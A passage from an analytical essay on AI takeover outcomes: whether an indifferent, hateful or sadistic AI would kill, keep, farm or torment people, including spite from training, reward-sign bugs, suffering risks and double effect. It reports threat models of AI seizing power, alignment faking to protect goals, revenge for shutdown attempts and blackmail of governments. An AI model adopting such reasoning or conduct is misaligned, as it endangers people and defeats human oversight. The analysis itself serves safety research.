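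The sceptical reader of the Redwood Research notes supposed that an AI loses one unit of value for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses for its own purposes. It would lose 8 billion units by killing 8 billion people, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing them. The reader took this as a case in which the AI spares people, and it does if it loses only the solar system by sparing them. But if sparing them delays the AI enough to lose it a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, it loses about 12,500 times as much by waiting as by killing everyone, so it would kill them.

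Greenblatt replied that he meant a different sort of caring, in which the AI is willing to give up a billionth of its resources, however many it turns out to have. He thinks this sort is fairly natural, and said that even people who reason in a utilitarian way probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics answered that humans may be unusual in this respect, and that an AI trained to get as much as possible of what it wants might not care in this way.

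This dispute doesn't arise in the three-fates model because it measures the AI's concern for people as a share of its total payoff. If the AI's concern is instead a fixed amount, that share shrinks as the AI stands to gain more elsewhere. The same faint kindness might be enough to save people from an AI confined to the solar system but not from one that could reach other galaxies.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is unlikely to care in either way. In *Its Favorite Things*, part of their book's supplement, they argue that almost any problem has a more efficient solution than humans, and that an AI probably won't care about people even slightly. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from the same supplement, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They mean their book's title the way someone might shout "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink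 poison, without claiming certainty, since a brilliant doctor might just save him.

### Nearly everyone or hardly anyone

Greenblatt's average of 50 percent could mean that half of humanity usually dies, or that either everyone or almost nobody does. Another forecaster expects the second, with a 29 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction of people alive, in zoo-like conditions, a 63 percent chance that it kills less than 1 percent of people, and an 8 percent chance of anything in between. Those figures include futures without a takeover. Given a takeover, they imply that about 89 percent of people die.

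Part of the forecaster's reasoning is that people would fight back if, for example, the oceans were about to boil. They might stop the AI in time, and if they couldn't, it would have a reason to kill them all. Defences also tend to fail all at once. Hospitals hold down deaths in an epidemic until they run out of room, and an army protects civilians until it loses. The forecaster also compares a takeover to an airliner accident. Most such accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are violent enough to kill some passengers and gentle enough to spare the others.

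The airliner is a weak comparison because an AI can decide to stop halfway, which nobody in a crash can do. If killing a third of humanity ended all serious resistance, killing the rest might not make the AI much safer. Greenblatt similarly said that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that avoiding bloodshed is often the plotters' best strategy. His critics objected that plotters usually need a population to rule and foreigners to trade with, and that an AI may need neither.

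If an AI is completely indifferent to humans, it seems more likely that very few or nearly all people would survive than that the possible outcomes would be spread evenly. Even if two thirds of humanity survived the takeover, the industry that followed would threaten all of them, and the AI would have no reason to protect them for their own sake. Large numbers would survive in the long run only if the AI had some use for them.

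### People worth keeping

An AI could have a use for living people without caring about any of them. The table lists the main possible uses, and the last column shows when each would stop being a reason to keep people alive.

| Why the AI keeps people | Who survives | In what state | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do work it needs | Those with the right skills or access | Fit enough to work | Machines do the work for less |
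| It needs allies while it takes over | Helpers, and perhaps the people they care about | Possibly close to normal life | It is strong enough without them |
| It wants to study them | A sample | Under observation, perhaps altered | It has learned enough |
| It might sell their minds later | Anyone whose brain it scans | Body dead, scan in storage | A buyer appears, or never |
| Others pay it to keep people | Whoever the payer asks for | Anything from ordinary life to a zoo | The payment stops |

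People's work would protect them most at the beginning, when an AI that had seized power but had few robots would need them to run power stations, mines and chip factories. They would live as long as those jobs lasted. The AI would depend on them completely, but it would also be working to end that dependence. An AI that needed human allies would have a reason to avoid mass killing for the same limited period, which Greenblatt mentions as one way a takeover could be less deadly.

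Research on humans might last longer but would require far fewer people. An AI curious about how evolved minds work might want a few thousand subjects, or might learn all it wanted from records and simulations. Some of the uses in the table could involve great suffering, because an indifferent AI would look after its workers and subjects only as far as the work or research required.

Storing brain scans would be the least resource-intensive way to preserve people. Soares accepts in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI might plausibly save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, who might then run them in something like a zoo. These people would first die in the ordinary sense, perhaps billions of years before anyone revived them. Greenblatt agrees that a scan nobody ever runs counts as death, but he thinks running some of them would take so few resources that almost any motive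 would be enough.

The last row of the table depends on outsiders who care about people. In the simplest case, the AI meets an alien civilisation as it spreads through space, and the aliens reward it for having kept humanity alive. A stranger version, called acausal trade, involves parties who can never communicate. Each works out what the other would want and provides it, reasoning that the other is doing the same. Christiano and Greenblatt take this possibility seriously. Soares wrote that one form of the idea had looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he examined it closely.

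Even if somebody did pay, the payer's wishes would decide how people lived. A payer who respected human choices might ask the AI to leave Earth alone, while one who was only curious might want just a few specimens or scans. Other commenters on Greenblatt's notes thought that an AI unsure who its customers would be might prefer to store everyone, since it could sell a stored copy to either kind of buyer and rebuild the solar system later if someone asked.

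If the AI had agreed only to keep people alive, it might use as few resources as possible to do so. Greenblatt suggests that it could let its industry grow at full speed until it was able to build shelters, move people into them, and then carry on, though the oceans outside might boil. He thinks that leaving Earth itself intact would take more resources, but still less than a billionth of what the AI had. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a more comfortable version, in which AIs that endorse human welfare at least slightly use fairly meagre resources to give people a good quality of life. People would never regain control of their future, and would lose most of what they might have had in the wider universe.

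## Who survives a hateful AI

People usually expect a hateful AI to keep its victims alive, because that is what AM does. For the expectation to hold, several things have to be true at once:

1. The AI wants people to suffer, as an end in itself.
2. It still wants this after thinking its goals over.
3. It can keep its victims alive and able to suffer.
4. Keeping them takes so few resources that the AI would rather have its victims than anything else it could do with those resources.
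5. The victims it wants are people who already exist.

### Wanting people to suffer, and going on wanting it

Many hateful AIs would leave no survivors. An AI that wanted to eliminate people would kill them, and a spiteful one might be content to frustrate the wishes of the dead. A hateful AI would keep people alive only if it were sadistic, and even then it may want to hurt only some of them. For example, an AI that wanted to hurt the engineers who once tried to shut it down, and was indifferent to everyone else, would keep only those engineers alive while its industry froze or starved the rest of humanity.

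The second premise matters because training may leave an AI with a jumble of motives, and an AI that has taken over has plenty of time to work out what it really wants. Ryan Greenblatt argues in the Redwood Research notes that an AI that did so would probably lose any wish to harm the people now living. Humans figure so heavily in training that an AI might acquire some goal about them, but he thinks that on reflection it would probably endorse something less specific than a concern with the particular people now alive. Similarly, a man who for years hated the neighbour's terrier that bit him as a boy might eventually decide that he objects to dangerous dogs in general.

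The Center on Long-Term Risk, however, describes how an AI's spite might become fixed. Agents generally try to keep their preferences, because an agent whose goals change will achieve less of what it wants now. In this scenario, an AI early in training has a loose collection of motives that help it score well, and some of these then form a coherent goal. Once the AI understands that it is in training, it behaves as its trainers want so that they won't change the goal. If the goal includes a motive such as "harm other agents in these circumstances", that motive could last indefinitely.

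The two arguments are about different stages. An AI's tendency to protect its goals would preserve spite only if the spite was still there when the goals settled, and Greenblatt doubts it would be. The Center accepts that this is an open question and says researchers might one day find that spiteful early motives never turn into a final goal of harming others.

### Keeping victims alive

The third premise is easy to accept for an AI that has taken over, because prisons and hospitals can already keep people alive against their will, though not past a natural lifespan. To keep them alive longer, the AI would have to stop ageing, as AM does, or scan people's brains and run the copies on computers.

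A sadistic AI would also have to avoid killing its victims while taking power. It would prefer a takeover with few deaths, but it might not have that option. If its only reliable way to win was a nuclear war or a pandemic, it would be left with only the survivors.

On the fourth premise, Greenblatt's estimate that keeping people alive takes well under a billionth of an AI's resources applies almost as well to a sadistic AI as to a kind one. In the comments on the Redwood Research notes, he adds that nearly all of the loss comes from the delay at the start, while the AI moves people into shelters. Giving them a star afterwards would take far less than one part in 10²⁰ of the resources in all the galaxies. Once its prisoners are in shelters, a sadistic AI would therefore save almost nothing by ever letting them die.

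If an AI's interest in a galaxy's resources would outweigh its slight concern for people, it would also outweigh a slight desire to make them suffer. One difference is that a sadistic AI's prisoners would resist, so it would have to guard them.

### Old victims and new ones

An AI that hates particular people, such as engineers it wants revenge on, can't replace them with newly made people, who have done nothing to it. An AI that hates humans in general has more choice, because it could breed new ones. AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", guards its last five victims so closely because it cannot replace them.

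An AI that values suffering for its own sake has no need of humans. Suppose it could build an artificial mind that suffered as much as a person but ran on one watt. The 100 watts that keep one person alive could run a hundred of these minds. If the AI cared only about total suffering, it would give the power to the artificial minds and let the people die.

The one-watt figure is invented, and nobody knows whether software can suffer. If it can, and if it needs less power than a human body, people alive today would fare about the same under a hateful AI as under an indifferent one, because both would have a better use for their atoms. But the hateful AI would cause vastly more suffering after they were gone.

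Such an AI might still keep some people for a time, because they would be available immediately, while artificial victims might take years to develop. It might also keep humans if it was unsure whether its artificial minds really suffered, since it could be confident that humans did.

The second and fifth premises are therefore in tension. An AI that hates the people now living would want to keep them, but Greenblatt expects reflection to remove wishes this specific. If reflection turned the wish into a general liking for suffering, the AI would still be sadistic but would no longer need us. I see no such tension if the AI hates humans as a species and never questions that hatred, which is roughly AM's position.

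### Skynet

If an AI's hatred is a wish to eliminate people, we should expect extinction. The best-known example is Skynet, the military computer network in James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984). Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains that Skynet came to see all people as a threat, not only the enemy, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. It started a nuclear war, and its machines then rounded up survivors in camps, where they kept some alive to load bodies. In the sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), the war kills three billion people, about half of the world's population at the time.

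Reese's account leaves it unclear whether Skynet wants people dead as an end in itself. If it kills them only because they are a threat, it should stop once they are harmless. The films never show whether it would, because the survivors fight back and start to win. Still, Skynet acts much like an AI that wants people dead for its own sake. Its use of prisoners to load bodies is consistent with this, since such an AI would use some people to kill the others faster.

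If Soares is right in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a completely indifferent AI would kill almost as many people as one that wanted to eliminate humanity. The two motives differ in what they would mean for possible exceptions, such as useful workers, people in hiding and stored brain scans. An AI that wanted people gone would have a reason to get rid of all of these, although if that wish was weak, a large enough payment might persuade it to keep the scans.

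Hateful and indifferent AIs may also differ in what they do to other animals. An indifferent AI that boiled the oceans would kill whales as well as people. An AI that hated only humans might have no wish to harm whales, though it would protect them only if it had some reason to. So an Earth with forests and whales but no people would suggest that the AI had targeted people, either because it hated them or because it cared about wildlife and thought people were bad for it.

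An indifferent AI would kill people at whatever pace suited its other plans, which could mean a famine lasting years. An AI that wanted people gone might wait longer before attacking, because a failed attack would leave many of them alive and on their guard. Once it was confident of winning, it would have a reason to hurry. Skynet kills half of humanity almost at once but still has not finished more than thirty years later, because the last people are well hidden and armed. An indifferent AI would be unlikely to hunt survivors like that unless they were dangerous.

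### Four ways an AI could become spiteful

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes four ways training could produce a spiteful AI. Developers train an AI by repeatedly adjusting it to score better on some measure, and a motive can develop because it improves the score.

First, spite makes threats believable. Suppose two AIs are bargaining over a shared supply of computing power, and either can wreck it if the talks fail. An AI without spite would gain nothing by wrecking it, so the other can ignore its threat. But if an AI knows the other would enjoy seeing it lose, it has good reason to give way. Training that rewards successful bargaining could therefore favour spite as a commitment device, something that binds an AI to a threat it would otherwise have no reason to carry out.

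Spite can also be a direct route to a high score. Some training schemes pit several agents against each other and keep the one that does best. If agent 1 has score f₁, the scheme favours whatever increases

P(f₁ = max fᵢ)

which is the probability that its score is the highest. The agent can increase this by doing better or by making the others do worse. Say it has 10 points and its only rival has 12. If it gives up 1 point to cost the rival 4, it wins by 9 to 8, even though both are worse off than before. After enough contests like this, it might come to want other agents to fail for its own satisfaction. The Center suggests choosing agents by their absolute scores, in which case the same move would simply lose it a point.

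The third way is imitation. An AI that learns from a person who often retaliates, even with nothing to gain, might learn to value retaliation. People also make mistakes that look like spite. Negotiators often overestimate how much one side must lose for the other to gain, and an AI that copied their behaviour could learn hostility from that mistake.

Finally, a motive that worked well in training could go wrong in new situations. The Center's example is a "grim trigger", a policy of cooperating until the other side cheats once and then punishing it forever. If this threat works perfectly, nobody cheats during training, so the AI never carries out the punishment and is never corrected for being far too harsh. It could then respond to the first real offence with a penalty its developers had never seen it impose.

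These routes would put different people at risk. An AI that learned spite as a bargaining tool might harm only those who defied it, and most people would have little power to defy an AI that had taken over. An AI that learned spite from contests might direct it at rivals, though the spite could spread to anyone who wanted anything. An AI that followed a grim trigger would never forgive a single offence. Imitation seems the most likely route to something like AM, because people have imagined endless punishments. The Center points out that various belief systems have condemned sinners to eternal torment.

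None of this guarantees sadism, and most of the four routes would need a further step to reach the first premise of the preservation argument. The routes are also mostly theoretical explanations of how training could favour spite, and they don't show how often this happens.

### The bug that reversed a reward

An AI could also come to aim at bad outcomes because of a mistake in its code. A small case occurred at OpenAI, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, reported. They were training a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a happier tone. Human raters saw four continuations at a time and picked the most positive one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second system that predicts what raters will like. They then trained the language model to get the highest possible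 value of

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's rating of a continuation, π is the probability the model in training gives to that text, and ρ is the probability the original model gave to it. The second term penalises the model for drifting from ordinary writing, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model could learn to produce nonsense that gets high ratings.

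While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote natural language but was optimised for the lowest possible ratings. Raters had been instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was.

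The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed only after training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "maximally bad output". They suggested letting any rater halt a training run, much as a Toyota worker can pull a cord to stop the assembly line.

There is no sign that the model hated its raters or wanted anything to happen to them. The researchers had built a fairly good guide to what people liked, and it worked just as well in reverse. But the model produced what the raters scored lowest, which was obscene text, rather than whatever would have hurt them most. A powerful AI with a reversed objective would similarly pursue whatever its training had marked as worst, which might be torture or something silly. For that to happen, the reversal would also have to go unnoticed until the AI took over, which is hard to imagine for an error this obvious.

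Bad training data can have a similar effect with no bug in the code. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models to prefer the harmful answer in 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance. The reward models then also preferred harmful answers when the questions were general. Control models, trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one counted as better, did not develop a general preference for harm. Language models trained on the same harmful pairs shifted far less than the reward models.

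A reward model only scores text, so it can't take over anything itself, but developers use reward models to train other systems. A reward model that had learned to give harmful text higher scores in general could presumably pass that tendency on to them. This would be harder to spot than the 2019 bug if the developers checked only the medical answers.

### Staying away from fates worse than death

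Yudkowsky proposed that developers guard against reversals of this sort by keeping their designs far from any design that poses a "hyperexistential risk", which is the risk of an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He made the proposal in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that covers AI alignment.

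Suppose developers write down a perfect description of human values, V, and build an AI to maximise it. Adding a single minus sign would make the AI maximise −V instead, so it would seek out whatever people would hate most. A blackmailer of the AI could also use V to find the worst possible outcome and threaten to bring it about.

One apparent fix is to add a decoy, W, so that the AI maximises V + W. W would make a harmless event the worst possible outcome, such as the existence of a sheet of paper with a certain long code on it. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with those sheets, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Yudkowsky thought this would fail because the AI would realise that the only reason to make such a sheet was that its goals penalised it, so it would leave W out when it designed its successor. Developers could instead choose a harmless event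 that would happen occasionally anyway, but they would have to weight it carefully to stop the AI from devoting all its efforts to preventing it.

His preferred solution was to keep the first powerful AIs ignorant of much of what people value, and especially of what people consider worse than death. Such an AI would do limited tasks and avoid any large effect on the world that its operators had not approved. If its goals were reversed, it might still kill everyone, but it would not know enough to work out what people dreaded most.

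Arbital explains why this approach works better against torture than against extinction. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it, so developers can't keep the two far apart and can only try to avoid mistakes. Far fewer goals would lead to an outcome like the one in Ellison's story, because most simple goals would just kill us. Developers can therefore try to stay well away from that outcome, and Yudkowsky thought that even a tiny chance of something so bad was worth reducing.

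The drawback is that developers would have to give up on teaching early AIs human values in general. They might still let an AI learn from human-labelled examples, as long as the labels put death and everything worse into a single category, "bad". But then the AI could not tell those outcomes apart. One reader objected that such an AI would have no preference if events forced it to choose between extinction and something worse. It also would not help a severely ill person who was begging to die.

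Another reader doubted that anyone could teach an AI what people value without also teaching it what they don't. To learn that someone values being free of pain, the AI has to compare that with being in pain. This objection seems even stronger for language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, including horror stories and histories of torture. A developer who starts from such a model starts with an AI that already has the knowledge Yudkowsky wanted to keep from it. Keeping that knowledge out of the AI's goals might still help, but a single bad goal could lead the system to use what it has learned about what people dread.

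### How likely is an AI that wants people dead?

Greenblatt estimates that, if AIs take over, there is about an 8 percent chance that many people die because AIs actively want to kill them, including about a 4 percent chance of extinction. In the Redwood Research notes, he put the chance that many people die as a by-product of industrial expansion at 25 percent, roughly three times as high, including a 15 percent chance of extinction.

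The 8 percent includes AIs that want to change people so much that Greenblatt counts the changed people as dead. An AI might do that without wishing them any harm, so the figure is not quite the chance of a hateful AI. Greenblatt also says that living people could suffer something worse than death, but he gives no probability for this.

An AI might want to hurt people because someone else was paying it to. Greenblatt finds it hard to see why anyone would pay to harm a powerless group, except to carry out a threat in which people suffer unless a third party gives in. In that case, he expects the result would probably be worse than death.

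A commenter on the Redwood Research notes asked why, if AIs act on faint motives, we should expect the faint motive to be kindness. An AI might have an equally faint wish for a more beautiful Earth or a bigger economy, and kill everyone while pursuing it. Greenblatt answered that he had allowed for such motives, and that an AI could take Earth apart and still keep people alive elsewhere using very few resources.

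Levin questioned in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026) whether a dangerous AI would be so reasonable. He wrote that when current AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinatory, psychotic or knowingly malicious persona, and he expects some of this to carry over to more powerful systems. His example is an AI that runs a physics experiment, finds that the result upsets its whole understanding of the world, and sets out to kill everyone even at great risk to itself.

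If Levin is right, Greenblatt's argument from reflection is less reassuring, because the AI might kill people before it had reflected. But an AI this unstable would be unlikely to become like AM, which had to keep wanting the same thing for 109 years. The unstable AI might instead kill everyone in a single episode.

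## Lasting suffering caused by an AI that does not care

An indifferent AI might keep its workers or research subjects in misery for a long time, so indifference may not be the milder fate it can seem. Even if every human died, which would end people's suffering, other suffering could go on. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out that futures in which humans go extinct could differ greatly in how much suffering they contain.

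### Suffering risks

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. It cites an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, so a civilization that spread across galaxies could contain far more misery than all of history even if only a small fraction of its inhabitants were miserable.

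*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts these risks by how the suffering comes about. In an incidental s-risk, an efficient way of achieving some goal produces suffering as a by-product, and whoever is pursuing the goal either doesn't care or won't give up enough to avoid it. In an agential s-risk, someone wants to do harm, for example out of sadism, hatred or a wish for revenge. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent; an example would be animals starving and eating one another on a great many planets.

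An indifferent AI would mostly create incidental s-risks, and a sadistic one would mostly create agential s-risks. But the categories don't match the two motives exactly, because DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* counts suffering from conflicts between AIs as agential, even if none of the AIs wants harm for its own sake.

There is little agreement about how likely any of this is. Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are about as probable as extinction. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours guesses that they are much less likely, but says it is hard to know because fewer than 50 people work explicitly on them. Neither estimate is specific to a takeover by an indifferent AI.

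### People and animals as livestock

Factory farming is Baumann's main example of suffering that nobody wants. Farmers want cheap meat, so they raise animals to turn feed into meat and keep them in the cheapest way, which makes the animals suffer. According to DiGiovanni, the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals every year since 1970, and was killing about 70 billion a year by 2020.

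Suffering can also last for decades even when no victim lives long. A chicken raised for meat usually lives only a few weeks before another takes its place. An indifferent AI that needed human workers or test subjects could treat people the same way. Unlike AM, it might be able to breed more people, and it would then need to keep each one alive only while that took fewer resources than raising a replacement.

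The suffering would stop once the AI found something else that did the same work with fewer resources, which might not take long. People and animals can certainly suffer, but it is quite uncertain how long a powerful AI would have a use for their bodies.

Farming people would also have to reach an enormous scale to count as an s-risk. Baumann says that even factory farming doesn't qualify, because an s-risk must exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude. An AI might have to breed people on many planets to cause that much suffering, and an AI that could settle those planets would be unlikely to need people. Being farmed for a few decades would still be very bad for the survivors of a takeover, even if it weren't an s-risk.

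### Minds created for research

An indifferent AI might instead create its victims inside a computer. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for an AI's mistreatment of beings that matter morally and exist within its own computations. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12* gives his example of an AI that simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys them.

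The AI in this example wants to make accurate predictions. To predict how people would react to a long power cut, it could simulate someone in a dark, freezing flat and watch what she does. If the simulation were detailed enough, it might contain a woman who actually felt cold and frightened, and the AI would delete her once it had its answer. If it ran a million slightly different versions, each containing a woman who experienced one hour before being deleted, they would add up to about 114 years of fear.

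An AI might also simulate the evolution of life on other planets to work out what sort of aliens it could meet. Such a simulation might include many generations of animals that starve, fall ill and eat one another. DiGiovanni notes that the AI might leave their suffering in place to keep the simulation accurate, or to save time and effort.

People who died in the takeover could end up in such experiments. An AI that had scanned their brains, perhaps to sell the scans later, would already have detailed models of human minds to run. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) holds that running an accurate emulation of a person's brain can count as that person's survival. On that view, someone who died in the takeover could wake up in the freezing flat.

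An AI might create some minds as workers rather than research subjects. Sotala and Gloor observe that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, which suggests it may be the simplest way to do so. They also discuss a theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which gradually build skills and friendships. An AI that supplied everything its workers needed might build them to feel fear but have little reason to make them feel joy.

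All these cases assume that software can suffer. Bostrom and Shulman think the right computation would be conscious whether it ran on neurons or silicon chips, but other philosophers reject this. If they are right, the woman in the flat feels nothing. Even a conscious program might not suffer. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that suffering also requires a self-model, states that feel bad, and "transparency", which roughly means that the system experiences those states as real, not as representations.

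The research cases also assume that the AI needs to simulate whole minds. It might not, just as a meteorologist can forecast rain without modelling every drop. But it could have many questions about how minds behave, and it would have no reason to avoid detailed simulations if they gave better answers. Mind crime would stop if the AI ran out of these questions or found a better way to answer them.

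### A goal that is nearly right

An AI could also create miserable minds because it wanted minds to exist but misunderstood what was good for them. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik calls such cases near misses, in which the AI's goal is close to human values but slightly wrong in a way that may be disastrous.

A reversed sign in the AI's code is the extreme example. In a milder one, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but it gets the design of a happy mind slightly wrong. It could fill galaxies with creatures whose slightly abnormal brains give them severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik points out that this would produce vastly less suffering for the same resources than a reversed sign would, because the AI isn't trying to make them suffer.

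The victims might not be human. Tomasik notes that a cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so an AI might simulate 28 cows with the resources needed to simulate one person. If it valued a happy cow at more than a twenty-eighth of a happy human, it might fill the universe with cows, and its mistake would then harm them instead of people.

Sotala and Gloor consider an AI that learns human values but gives some of them the wrong weight. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would give women improper sexual dreams, which they thought more important to prevent than the pain. An AI that gave too much weight to such values, perhaps because it had learned them from historical records, might preserve a great deal of suffering for reasons that almost nobody now accepts.

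An AI that makes a near miss may be neither indifferent nor hateful. It may give some weight to something like welfare, and it does not want anyone to suffer. But its mistake would be hard to stop. A farmer can replace a chicken with a machine because he only wants the meat, but this AI wants the minds themselves, so it could not replace them in the same way. Telling it that the minds were miserable would help only if it cared about what people had meant by "happy". If it cared only about its own faulty definition, it would keep making them.

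Tomasik thinks that near misses are most likely when developers partly succeed in giving an AI human values. If they never tried, the AI's values would be too far from human ones for a near miss, and if they fully succeeded, there would be no error. He doubts, however, that a near miss would always cause more suffering than a paperclip maximizer. An AI that had learned most human values might at least avoid creating creatures that were being tortured or eaten alive, while a paperclip maximizer would simulate such creatures if doing so were useful.

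### Useful suffering and wanted suffering

An indifferent AI would stop making its workers or subjects suffer when it no longer had a use for them, though it might do so by killing them. It would also replace them with something that couldn't suffer if that worked better. A sadistic AI would have neither reason to stop, because the suffering itself would be what it wanted.

An indifferent AI would also not add pain for its own sake, but it wouldn't use resources to relieve it either. If it wanted only the results of an operation, it might not bother with an anaesthetic, even though surgery works at least as well with one. A sadistic AI would look for ways to make the operation hurt more.

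An AI with no ill will might also make people suffer to carry out a threat against someone who cared about them. It would have reason to make the suffering severe, because a mild threat might not work.

With the same resources, a sadistic AI could therefore cause far more suffering than an indifferent one. To illustrate a related point, Tomasik supposes in the Reducing Suffering essay that the future will by default contain about a millionth as much suffering as it could. If an indifferent AI caused that much, a sadistic AI that used all its resources to cause suffering would cause about a million times as much.

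The comparison changes if the sadistic AI has only a faint wish to hurt people. Suppose it uses a billionth of its resources to create as much suffering as possible and the rest to make paperclips. If suffering increases in proportion to the resources used, its deliberate torture is a billionth of the possible total, a thousand times less than the suffering the indifferent AI causes by accident. The faintly sadistic AI would also cause accidental suffering while making paperclips, so a typical victim of either AI would probably be suffering as a by-product.

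These figures are invented, and the real amount of accidental suffering could be zero. But they show that an AI's motive alone does not determine how much suffering there would be. Motive is a better guide to how badly the people an AI chose to torment would suffer, since an indifferent AI would have no reason to give anyone the worst life possible.

### Would the AI find a substitute?

A capable AI might soon find a better alternative to anything that suffers, because pain can damage bodies, distract workers and make them resist. Sotala and Gloor discuss a version of this argument by West, who wrote in 2017 that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". People farm animals because this is the most efficient way to get meat, and would stop if growing meat from cells became more efficient. Machines have similarly reduced the demand for forced labour. Bostrom and Shulman also think it may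 be more feasible to create digital minds that achieve important goals without suffering.

The most efficient method isn't always the kindest. Factory farming made meat production more efficient, but it made life worse for a huge number of animals. West accepts that a desire for efficiency could still lead to great suffering, for example in computer games with sentient characters. DiGiovanni argues that an s-risk from digital workers is unlikely if it is very easy to design minds that suffer little or not at all. If it is hard, some of those in power may not have enough reason to make the effort, and an indifferent AI would have no moral reason to make it.

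The argument from substitutes seems strongest for living people and animals, because they need food, space and guards. It is weaker for simulations meant to predict how a frightened person behaves, because a model that leaves out the fear may give the wrong answer. It doesn't apply to near misses, where the AI's goal requires the minds themselves.

An AI might not wait for a painless substitute even where one is possible. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that aims to maximise happiness and minimise suffering, and that accepts Bostrom's estimate that each second's delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. If robots that could suffer were ready first, it might send them at once rather than spend time designing painless ones.

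## Harm as an aim, as a means and as a side effect

People often divide the harm an AI might do into targeted harm, which falls on victims because of who they are, and collateral harm, which is a side effect of something else the AI does. Targeted harm could come from an indifferent AI as well as a hateful one. An indifferent AI might, for example, kill engineers because they could build a rival to it, even though it had nothing against them.

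The word "targeted" covers both harm that an AI wants for its own sake and harm that it uses to get something else, so it is clearer to divide harm into three cases than two. Suppose an AI has taken control of a regional power grid and cuts off a town of 20,000 people in January. If it wants the residents to freeze, the harm is its aim. If it is keeping the town dark until the government hands over a computing centre, the harm is a means. If it wants the electricity for its own computers, the harm is a side effect.

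The residents are equally cold in each case, but only the AI that wants them to freeze is hateful. The AI that takes the electricity may know for certain that people will die, but their deaths are still a side effect because they don't help it get the electricity.

### The doctrine of double effect

According to the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs.

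The usual modern example involves two bomber pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Both may kill the same number of people. Supporters of the doctrine of double effect condemn the terror bomber but think the tactical bomber may be justified.

Neither pilot wants civilians dead for its own sake. Debates about the doctrine mostly leave out harm caused as an end in itself because, as McMahan (1994) points out in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, few people dispute that it is wrong, except perhaps when the victim deserves it. So the doctrine separates the AI that blackmails the government from the AI that takes the electricity, both of which are indifferent. Sorting AIs only by whether they intend to hurt people would group the blackmailer with the sadist.

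Supporters of the doctrine don't excuse every side effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, plausible versions require people to minimize the harm, and Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that they must accept extra risk or give up some benefit to do so. A pilot who regretted civilian deaths might wait until a factory's workers had gone home, but an indifferent AI would not wait until spring to take the town's electricity if waiting slowed its work at all.

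### Wanting the atoms but not the deaths

Yudkowsky's AI that uses people's atoms is harder to classify. It needs the material in their bodies, but its plan would still work if people could somehow live on without their bodies. Their deaths might therefore be only a side effect.

Philippa Foot mocked this kind of reasoning in a story that Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) quote in *Quinn on Double Effect*. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, floodwater is rising, and the explorers trapped behind him have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to argue that they didn't want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces.

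In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) used the term "direct agency" for cases where an agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and this contributes to their harm. The agent doesn't have to strictly intend the harm. An AI that turns human bodies into raw material harms people directly in this sense, even if it doesn't need them dead. If it takes a town's electricity, the harm to residents is not direct, because they have no role in its plan.

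Quinn thought direct harm was harder to justify because the agent treats the victims as if they were there for his purposes. Fischer and colleagues disagreed. They imagined a bomb in a library, next to some valuable books. In one version, we send Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to carry it away, and it kills her. In another, we move the bomb ourselves to the table where she is working, and it kills her there. We use her in the first version and merely ignore her in the second, but they found the two equally hard to justify. They thought the pointlessness of her death was part of what made the second version so objectionable. If they are right, the people an indifferent AI ignores may have as strong a complaint as the people it uses.

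### Victims an AI needs and victims in its way

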